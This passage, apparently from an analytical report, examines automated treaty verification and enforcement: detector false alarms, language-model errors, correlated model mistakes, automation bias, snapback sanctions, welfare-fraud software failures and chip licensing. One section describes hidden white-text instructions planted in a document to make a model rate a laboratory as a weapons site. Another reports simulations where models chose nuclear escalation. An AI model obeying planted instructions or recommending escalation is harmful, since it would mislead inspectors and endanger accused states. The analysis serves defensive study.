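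Making a detector harder to fool can also make it more likely to wrongly flag compliant operators. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software and tested them on the November recordings. The basic version, which had learned from ordinary work, wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts. The other version, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, flagged all of them, even though its examples of inference came from similar work by models that read text without generating any.

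Kimpson's versions were less accurate than the originals on the original recordings, and the measuring equipment was different, so the 100% may partly reflect those differences. But inspectors who took a detector from one country to another would face such differences too. After any change meant to catch more cheating, they would need to remeasure the false-alarm rate on each site's permitted work.

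## When an AI interprets the evidence and people check it

A detector can flag a chip, but someone still has to judge whether a government has broken a treaty, and under existing agreements people do this. The only government proposal to bring AI into that judgement concerns biological weapons. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised an AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". The convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It is one of the treaties that the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking in the yellow rain affair, and it still has no inspectorate that could settle such a charge.

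### What Washington has specified

The White House published no plan to go with the speech, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation, a broader and vaguer goal than a verification system. More detail came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva during a meeting of the treaty's members. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question.

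The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in the treaty's annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect an attack early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI in his last paragraph, where he discussed verification. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that AI-assisted verification worked, and The Trench reported that the speakers sidestepped the question. CBW Events (2025), which publishes independent daily reports on the treaty's meetings, saw DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political interest but noted that many aspects were unresolved.

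The treaty's members have been negotiating separately over how to strengthen it, and by the end of August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft would create a new group to discuss verification, though American diplomats had questioned whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. CBW Events recorded no discussion of the AI proposal at the ninth session. The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

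Nothing in the American statements describes an AI enforcer. At most, software would help people find and interpret evidence.

### What critics think AI could do

This treaty is unusually hard to verify because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a biological weapon. Software that reads every document about a fermentation tank still cannot determine what its owner intends to grow in it next year. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called the technical objections to Trump's proposal well founded and wrote that no expert expected AI to solve this problem alone. Fluegel still urged diplomats to use the opportunity, since the United States had rejected a verification plan in 2001 and Russia had called Trump's idea "brilliant".

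*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described using AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the treaty as largely untested. Governments had not yet used AI tools even for their routine reports. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wanted better reporting and an internationally recognised assessment of each country's compliance alongside any new technology.

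The Georgetown Security Studies Review article *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* offers the most concrete design. Software would compare each government's annual report with its budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers, then pass discrepancies to a human analyst. It might flag a sudden rise in purchases of equipment for handling dangerous germs, or a laboratory that stopped publishing. A new vaccine programme could explain the purchases, and a lost grant could explain the lack of publications, so the article treats the flags as leads for questions and rules out automated verdicts.

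The software would also scrutinise some states far more than others. Of the 113 governments that submitted annual reports, 74 restricted access to them and 39 made them public. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the reports it read, it would cast suspicion on about two of the 39 open governments and on none of the 74, unless those governments let it read their reports too. An open government could avoid this risk by restricting its own report, which would leave less information available to the public.

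### How a language model can misjudge a case

The software for this work would probably include a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It can read thousands of pages in many languages and assess them in writing, and many models can also interpret images. Its errors differ from those of a power meter.

A language model can invent evidence. It produces text that is plausible given the text it has processed, whether or not the file supports it, so it may cite an inspection that never took place or attribute a real quotation to the wrong laboratory. How often this happens depends partly on training. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions chosen to be hard. One, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer model declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. OpenAI argued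 that developers encourage guessing because they usually score models on correct answers alone. Those rates don't carry over to a model that is given the documents, but an inspector would still want the model that declines more often, because treaty evidence is often ambiguous and inspectors need to know when it is.

Reviewers may find misread evidence harder to notice than invented evidence, because the source exists when they look it up. A model might take "culture" in a translated document to mean bacteria when the document is about a museum, or mistake a grain silo in a satellite photograph for a fermentation plant. It would then report the mistake as fluently as everything else.

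Unfamiliar cases are also difficult because proven treaty breaches are rare. A model has few to learn from but many accusations, some of them false. American reports repeated the yellow rain accusation for years, and a model trained on them could learn the alleged symptoms but not the explanation that the yellow spots were bee droppings. It might also learn that explanation and wrongly apply it to a real attack. Nobody has measured how often either error would happen in treaty work.

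Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the claims a well-calibrated model makes with 90% confidence are true. A model can be well calibrated in testing but not in use, even if it doesn't change, because breaches may be rarer in use. Suppose developers test a model on case files, half of which describe real breaches, and nine in ten of the accusations it makes with 90% confidence are true. Evidence that earns that rating is then nine times as common in breach files as in innocent ones. If only one file in a hundred describes a breach once the treaty is in force, the odds that such an accusation is true are 9 × (1 ÷ 99), or 1 to 11, so about 8% of these accusations are true. Developers can correct for this if they know how common breaches are, but they would not know this for a new treaty.

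### Evidence planted for the machine

A hostile government could also fabricate evidence tailored to the model. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the US National Defense University, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warned that states could use AI to work out what a monitoring system can detect and under what conditions, and then deceive it. They were mainly concerned with states hiding violations, but the same knowledge would help someone frame an innocent state.

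False evidence is easiest to plant in open sources. A forger could publish fifty reports of a strange illness near a rival's laboratory, each worded differently and posted from a different account. A person might notice that none of the accounts has any history, but a model that counts reports could treat them as fifty independent confirmations.

Another method is to hide instructions in a document. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it does not always keep them apart. A document could contain an instruction to rate the laboratory as a weapons site, written in white letters on a white page. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and filter documents for them, but a treaty body would have to assume that some get through. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposed random checks and regular attacks on the system by friendly testers.

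The possibility of forgery also helps the guilty, because a government caught by real evidence can say that somebody planted it. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* noted that recent chemical and biological incidents had already led to such disputes, with one side calling the allegations fake and the other defending them. Inspectors therefore need to know where each piece of evidence came from, which a model's summary tends to leave out.

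### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

A treaty body might have several models from different companies interpret the evidence, and act only if the models agree. This works if their errors are independent, as they are for the electricity and traffic tests in the data-centre example. But companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may learn the same mistakes.

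*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The errors were correlated, more strongly between models that shared a developer or an underlying architecture and between models that were individually more accurate. The last result is awkward for a treaty body, which would want the most accurate models it could get. Some of the agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer is often closer to the truth than the others and good models will tend to choose it.

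*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answer 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The researchers cited a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

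If three forecasting models make errors of the same typical size, averaging their answers reduces that error by 42% when the errors are independent, by 32% at a correlation of 0.2 and by only 8% at 0.77. Averaging a hundred models at a correlation of 0.77 would reduce it by 12%. The effect of correlation would be larger for accusations. Suppose each model wrongly accuses 5% of compliant states. A second model would confirm 5% of the first one's false accusations if their errors were independent, but 78% at a correlation of 0.77.

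The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the mistakes the models share. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if none of them reasoned badly. The comparison with humans is rough because the human range came from earlier work on other questions. The correlation could also be lower or higher for treaty evidence. It could be higher, for example, because a forged document would mislead every model that read it.

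Giving the models different evidence would help more. One could get only satellite images and another only purchase records, so a forger would have to fake both. Even then, a treaty body would have to test the models on cases with known answers to measure how often they were wrong together.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Most proposals deal with these errors by requiring a person to confirm the machine's conclusions. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026), for example, argues that AI cannot replace human judgement on whether a state has complied. Armies have tried human confirmation under harsh conditions. The American Patriot system uses radar and software to track and classify approaching objects and advise its crew, who can fire manually or let the computer fire.

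On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might fire, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The transmitter that should have identified the plane as friendly was probably not working.

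The crew believed the missile was coming for them, and they had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they had no direct data link to headquarters and knew less about the air traffic. They had trained to recognise generic threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed if they had waited.

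On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks during the main phase of the war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That much automation might suit a heavy missile attack, but with several thousand friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare misclassification was likely to kill someone on the crew's own side. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

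### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid wrongly recommended an action, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

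If treaty reviewers did no better than the students, they would approve 65% of the false alarms put to them. In the earlier example of 500 data centres, that would leave about 119 mistaken penalties a year, compared with nine if reviewers caught 95% of false alarms. But students watching gauges for course credit have little reason to question an alarm, and a treaty official would have more time and more at stake.

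People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reported a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task in a national-security setting with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

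The experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it does not show how a course would affect them. Still, it is a reason to be careful with short courses, which might bring a sceptical diplomat to the level of knowledge at which people trust AI too much.

Training looks more promising in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. According to the study, however, correcting excessive trust does not correct algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. A treaty reviewer with that tendency would dismiss true alarms. Some failures also begin when senior officers decide to field a flawed system, and a careful operator cannot fully make up for that.

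### Simulated crises

In 2025 a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also tested what several language models recommend when governments confront each other, using 400 crisis scenarios. Given the same facts, some models recommended escalation markedly more often than others. Models that make the same factual errors can therefore still recommend different policies, and a government's choice of model partly determines the advice it gets.

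Kenneth Payne of King's College London went further in February 2026 by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of 21 games. The games had no real casualties and no human colleagues to restrain the models, so the figure is a poor guide to what a cabinet would do with the same advice. A treaty body would need to know how often a person with the power to decide would reject a bad recommendation, and neither simulation measured that.

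### What a human check needs

People do catch machine errors when they have time, independent data and the authority to refuse. Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the satellites, and radars that showed no missiles. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but only a minute to decide and no second source. The Soviet pilot who saw the Korean airliner's flashing lights had orders to fire anyway. A treaty can give reviewers the time, data and authority they need more easily than an army under attack can.

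The time reviewers have for each flag depends largely on how many flags they receive. The power-use detector described earlier would raise 1,440 false flags a day across 500 sites if each five-minute recording counted separately. At 20 minutes per flag, reviewing them would occupy 60 people working eight hours a day, and they would soon learn that nearly every flag was false. In the example with 199 alarms a year, a small team would have more than a day for each. People can therefore check flags properly only if false alarms are rare enough, so designers have to reduce the false-alarm rate before they rely on human review.

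Reviewers need the original documents and a record of where each came from. If they read only the AI's summary, they can judge whether it is well argued, but not whether the inspection it cites took place. They should also write down their own judgement before seeing the model's. The accused government is another source, because it may know of an innocent explanation, such as a weather simulation or a new vaccine plant. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposed notifying the government of the concern with explicit reasons, then giving it time to reply in writing, and holding formal consultations only if questions remain.

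The authority to overrule an automated system has to come with protection for the reviewers who use it. An official who wrongly overrules the system will have to explain why, while one who wrongly agrees with it can blame the software. Unless the treaty body treats the two mistakes alike, its reviewers will learn to agree with the system. Some welfare agencies have gone further and penalised people without any human review.

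A treaty body can test whether its reviewers meet the standard by slipping files with a known innocent explanation into the queue, each with a false accusation from the model, and counting how many accusations the reviewers reject. If they reject all of 60, then by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, we can be 95% confident that they would approve fewer than about 5% of similar ones. The body would have to mix in real breaches, or reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. It would also have to write some of the innocent explanations itself, because the model is least likely to miss the ones its developers thought of.

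## Sanctions that start automatically

Reviewers can stop a mistaken penalty only if it cannot take effect until they decide. A treaty can instead impose the penalty by default after a certain event, unless someone acts to prevent it. The best-known example, which involves no software, is the "snapback" in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). The resolution endorsed Iran's nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted sanctions that it had imposed since 2006.

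### The thirty-day clock

Sanctions normally need a new Security Council vote. At least nine of the 15 members must vote for them, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. A permanent member friendly to Iran could therefore have blocked new sanctions even after a clear breach.

Under snapback, any state in the deal can notify the Council of an issue that it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than one to reimpose them. If no member proposes the resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless it passes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

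A permanent member that accuses Iran of a breach can also veto the resolution that would stop the sanctions, so it can ensure that they take effect whatever the other 14 members think. Neither the IAEA nor anyone else has to find a breach first.

The deal puts some steps before the notification. A joint commission of the participants has 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers then have another 15, and a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period. The commission may take up to five more days to consider that opinion. Without extensions, a complaint that went through every step would reach the Council after about 35 days and bring back sanctions after about 65. The accuser can also stop the process by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

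### What the default does to errors

The default matters most when a treaty body cannot agree. Suppose a body receives 100 accusations, judges 40 correctly and deadlocks on the other 60, with true and false accusations equally likely to end in deadlock. The guilty states among the 60 go unpunished if deadlock means no penalty, while the innocent ones are punished if it means a penalty. The table shows the result for three invented levels of accuracy.

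| Share of accusations that are true | Breaches that go unpunished if deadlock means no penalty | Mistaken penalties if deadlock means a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 12 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 8% | 5 | 55 |

Reversing the default is a reasonable tradeoff when most accusations are true. But in the earlier example of 500 data centres, only 8% of alarms were true, and at that rate the body would impose 55 mistaken penalties to punish five more breaches. Accusations by governments should be more accurate than raw alarms because a government can check before accusing, though the yellow rain affair and the 1997 tremor show that it may not check well.

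Delay usually helps an accused state, whose allies can obstruct a vote, but under snapback it helps the accuser, which only has to prevent agreement until the deadline passes. If a treaty let an AI enforcer make the notification that starts the countdown, one false alarm could start it, and governments that disagreed about the alarm might be unable to stop it.

### The snapback of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, according to Dawn's *Bid to lift UNSC nuclear sanctions on Iran fails to pass*. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, the UN reported. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, but the proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before Resolution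 2231 was due to expire.

Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. The reversed default still determined the outcome, because Russia and China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution even if the same nine members had supported it.

France's representative said that IAEA reports documented how Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits. Iran denied any breach. China acknowledged that Iran had scaled back its compliance but blamed the United States, which left the deal in 2018. The dispute was therefore more about whether the three European governments had the right to start the snapback process than about whether a sensor or an inspector had made a mistake. It provides little evidence of how often snapback would penalise a compliant state.

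Russia argued that the three governments had themselves repeatedly violated the deal and so could not invoke the mechanism. A letter circulated by the UN (2025) objected that the process has to begin with a referral under the deal's own dispute steps. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. The resolution's snapback paragraph does require only a notification, but the deal attached to it describes one that includes an account of the accuser's good-faith efforts to use the dispute steps first. If the Europeans had begun those steps on 28 August and used the full 65 days, they would have finished on 1 November, after the resolution's expiry date.

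A related dispute arose in 2020, when the United States claimed a "fixed right to initiate snapback" although it had left the deal two years earlier. In a letter that the UN (2020) circulated, the United States argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. The UN did not restore the sanctions at that time.

Snapback removes the vote on whether to impose a penalty, but someone still has to decide whether the accuser has triggered it properly, and the resolution doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

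### Sanctions that only some governments recognise

More than a year later, governments disagree about whether the sanctions exist. The UN says its permanent staff treat them as back in force and have restored the sanctions list. The United States says that every member state must apply an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets. Russia maintains that no snapback occurred. In a letter dated 2 December 2026, Iran again said that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that everything established under it had ended too, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

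The sanctions returned by default, but the people meant to oversee them had to be appointed, and Russia and China could block the appointments. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), they rejected eight proposed members of an expert panel in April. In September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, and the sanctions committee still had no chair. The dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees.

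Washington has since sought a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). One option is a team that includes the United States and the three governments that triggered snapback (NDTV, 2026, *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*). Such a team could collect evidence, but it would be a poor substitute for impartial experts if someone disputed that evidence.

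The state of Iran's nuclear material has also become harder to determine. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after military attacks began. In October 2026 its director general told the Council that the agency still could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

A mistaken snapback would be difficult to undo. People and companies on a UN sanctions list can ask for removal, but lifting the sanctions on Iran as a whole would take a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

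### Michigan's fraud software

Government agencies that automated thousands of penalties and later had to recheck them provide better evidence of error rates than snapback, which has been used only once. In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process unemployment benefits and look for fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reported that the system cost $52 million and was meant partly to remove human review from the claims process. Until August 2015 the software could find people guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

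One rule caused many of the errors. The agency had quarterly earnings figures, but benefits depend on weekly earnings, so it spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages, which accounted for 72% of the reversals in that stage of the review.

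*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the final figures for the review, which covered 49,910 people. Among 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled.

The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from an earlier, partial review. That review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

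If each accusation is counted as an alarm, the final review suggests that about 15% of the software's unaided alarms were true, compared with 56% of those an investigator had handled. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference does not measure what human review adds. Investigators also let through almost 10,000 accusations that their agency later withdrew. The review cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm probability, because it left out the honest claimants whom the software never accused.

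Most people whose findings the agency reversed had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often detected a real overpayment, which the agency punished as a more serious offence, like the late form punished as secret training.

The agency treated its averages as proof, so the accused had to show that the averages were wrong. Many may not have known in time that they needed to. The state auditor found that the agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal before the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, and the agency eventually reversed about 70% of the others, so failure to appeal was a poor sign of guilt. During the review, the agency took back the burden of proof by withdrawing findings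 based on averages unless an employer supplied weekly wages.

The software made decisions on its own for 22 months, some of them on claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. The agency took two more years to finish its review, after which it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after the software started work, Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million class action settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

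### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error using a whole year's income. From 2015, the government's welfare department averaged each person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Where the average was higher, the department demanded repayment of a supposed debt.

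Suppose a student earned A$26,000 during 13 fortnights of full-time work, then received benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reported no income. The software would average the earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year and calculate A$13,000 of undeclared income. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor who analysed the scheme for a public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He warned about the practice in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

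The scheme shifted responsibility for proving whether a debt existed from the welfare agency to the recipient, according to a critic quoted in the legal magazine LSJ. It covered income as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The royal commission into the scheme called this burden unreasonable in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

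In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million. Australia has no reversal rate comparable with Michigan's because the government dropped the debts based on averaging as a group instead of rechecking each one. In the preface printed in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

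Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept the method until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* noted that tribunals had rejected averaging in many individual cases by then. Those decisions could help the people who appealed, but the department kept applying the rule to everyone else. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

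### From benefit claimants to states

A treaty monitor could make nearly the same averaging mistake. Suppose a data centre uses 9,000 megawatt-hours in a month, all of it for a permitted job that ran for ten days, but reports only the monthly total. The operator correctly declares no work on the other 20 days. Software that spread the total evenly would find 300 megawatt-hours a day for the idle days and report undeclared work. If it judged every site under the treaty, it would wrongly flag every operator whose workload was uneven. Reviewers who corrected only the cases brought to them would leave the averaging rule in place.

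The 85% reversal rate does not carry over to treaties, because it reflects one agency's rules and the people it accused. There is also less reason to automate treaty enforcement. Welfare agencies handle huge numbers of claims, but a treaty has at most about 200 parties, so a small staff can examine each accusation if the monitor does not produce too many alarms.

States can defend themselves much better than people who have just lost their jobs. A government has lawyers who will read the notice, and its intelligence services may discover who planted a false signal. It may also have powerful allies, as Iran did in Russia and China, which sit on the Council and have obstructed enforcement since the sanctions returned. But claimants in Michigan and Australia could go to courts with the power to make their governments pay, whereas Iran could not do the equivalent because no court can order the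 Security Council to lift sanctions.

A sanctioned state can also retaliate. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Accusers are likely to be more careful with a state that can hurt them, so automatic penalties may fall most often on states with few allies and little to retaliate with, whether or not they cheat more than others.

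## Disabling chips by mistake

Sanctions depend on other governments to carry them out, and some refuse. A command that disabled AI chips remotely would not need their help and would take effect within seconds, even in a state that had done nothing wrong.

Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to build that power into chips. A chip could need a licence, a digitally signed permission that expires unless the issuer renews it. It could refuse to work outside an approved area (geofencing). Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, to stop large groups of them from training a model together.

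### What exists and what is only a design

Location checks are the furthest along. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said that some AI cloud companies outside the United States must use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Each chip carries a digital certificate from the factory, which the software uses to sign readings such as power use, temperature and network delay before sending them to Nvidia (CafeF, *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, 2026). As described, the tool monitors chips but does not disable them.

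The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

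An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required every covered chip to permit location verification. The version that the House committee approved in March, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections instead. That choice affects the number of false alarms, because a slow network doesn't change an inspector's count of the chips in a building.

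The act would let officials locate smuggled chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. He told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

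In March the chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Chinese officials suspect that Nvidia's chips contain more than a tracker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, which are hidden ways to shut them down remotely. According to Sharma's opinion column *'Kill switch'* (2026), there is no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation. The dispute remains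 unsettled because manufacturers can change what a chip does after selling it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, suggests that a routine firmware update could add location checks to chips already abroad. A Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder whether an update could add other functions too.

Limits on data exchange are mostly still designs. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their connection to other chips is too slow for training and just fast enough to carry the text of users' questions and answers. They thought manufacturers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology. They also described a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that would decide which other chips that chip could work with. They estimated that engineers could design and test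 one version in less than two years.

### When a licence does not arrive

No government has adopted Foster's licence plan, so its failures can only be inferred from how it would work. The issuer signs a short message that names the chip and gives an expiry date. The chip checks the signature against a key stored inside it and runs until that date. A compliant chip is left without a valid licence if the issuer's server breaks down, a clerk enters the wrong serial number, or the chip's clock runs fast. The chip then stops working, unless it was designed to fail open, meaning that it keeps running without a licence.

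Telephone networks have already had a similar failure. In December 2018, millions of customers of O2, a British mobile operator, lost data service for about a day because a certificate had expired in software made by Ericsson, a Swedish supplier. Because nobody had chosen to cut them off, there was no decision to review.

Longer licences would prevent most such failures. If a chip renews a 30-day licence every week, the licence always has at least 23 days left, so a server outage would have to last more than three weeks to stop a compliant chip. With one-day licences that renew only at the last minute, an hour's outage would stop about one chip in 24. But with a 30-day licence, a state could start cheating just after a renewal and run its chips for up to 30 days, even if the issuer noticed at once.

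Letting chips keep running when they lose contact with the server would protect compliant users from outages of any length, but a cheater could disconnect the chips and carry on using them. The issuer may be able to tell an accident from cheating by looking at which chips have lost contact. If chips in forty countries lose contact in the same minute, the server has probably failed. If one site loses contact while its neighbours remain connected, the issuer should phone it. A cheater could exploit a rule that let all chips run during a general outage by attacking the server to cause one. A backup channel, such as an inspector carrying a signed renewal code to the site, would help with both problems.

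### What signal delay can prove

A delay-based location check uses a landmark server, a computer whose position is known. The server sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs its reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a round trip of 3 ms means the chip is at most about 300 km away. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to reply. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, officials can only rule out that the chip is further away.

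If network congestion adds 5 ms, the round trip takes 8 ms and the distance limit rises to 800 km, which may reach across a border. The chip has not moved, but its response time is no longer enough to show that it is in the right country. In some places even a small delay is too much. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the nearest stretch of the Chinese border, so a landmark server there could rule out China only if the reply took less than about 1.4 ms.

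Congestion only lengthens the delay, so it can make a chip that hasn't been moved look too far away, but it can't make a smuggled chip look closer. To do that, a smuggler has to fake the chip's identity. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the chip's private key as the main security problem. With the key, a computer next to the landmark server could reply in the chip's name while the chip was in another country. A check based on delay alone would then flag an operator with a poor connection and pass the smuggled chip.

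Repeating the measurement removes the effect of most random delays, because the fastest reply sets the limit. If congestion independently slows nine signals in ten, the chance that it slows all of them is about 0.5% for 50 signals and 0.003% for 100. But if a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable and traffic takes a detour for a week, every reply that week will be late. Landmark servers in several directions would help, since the chip must be within the limit set by each of them and one broken cable may not affect them all.

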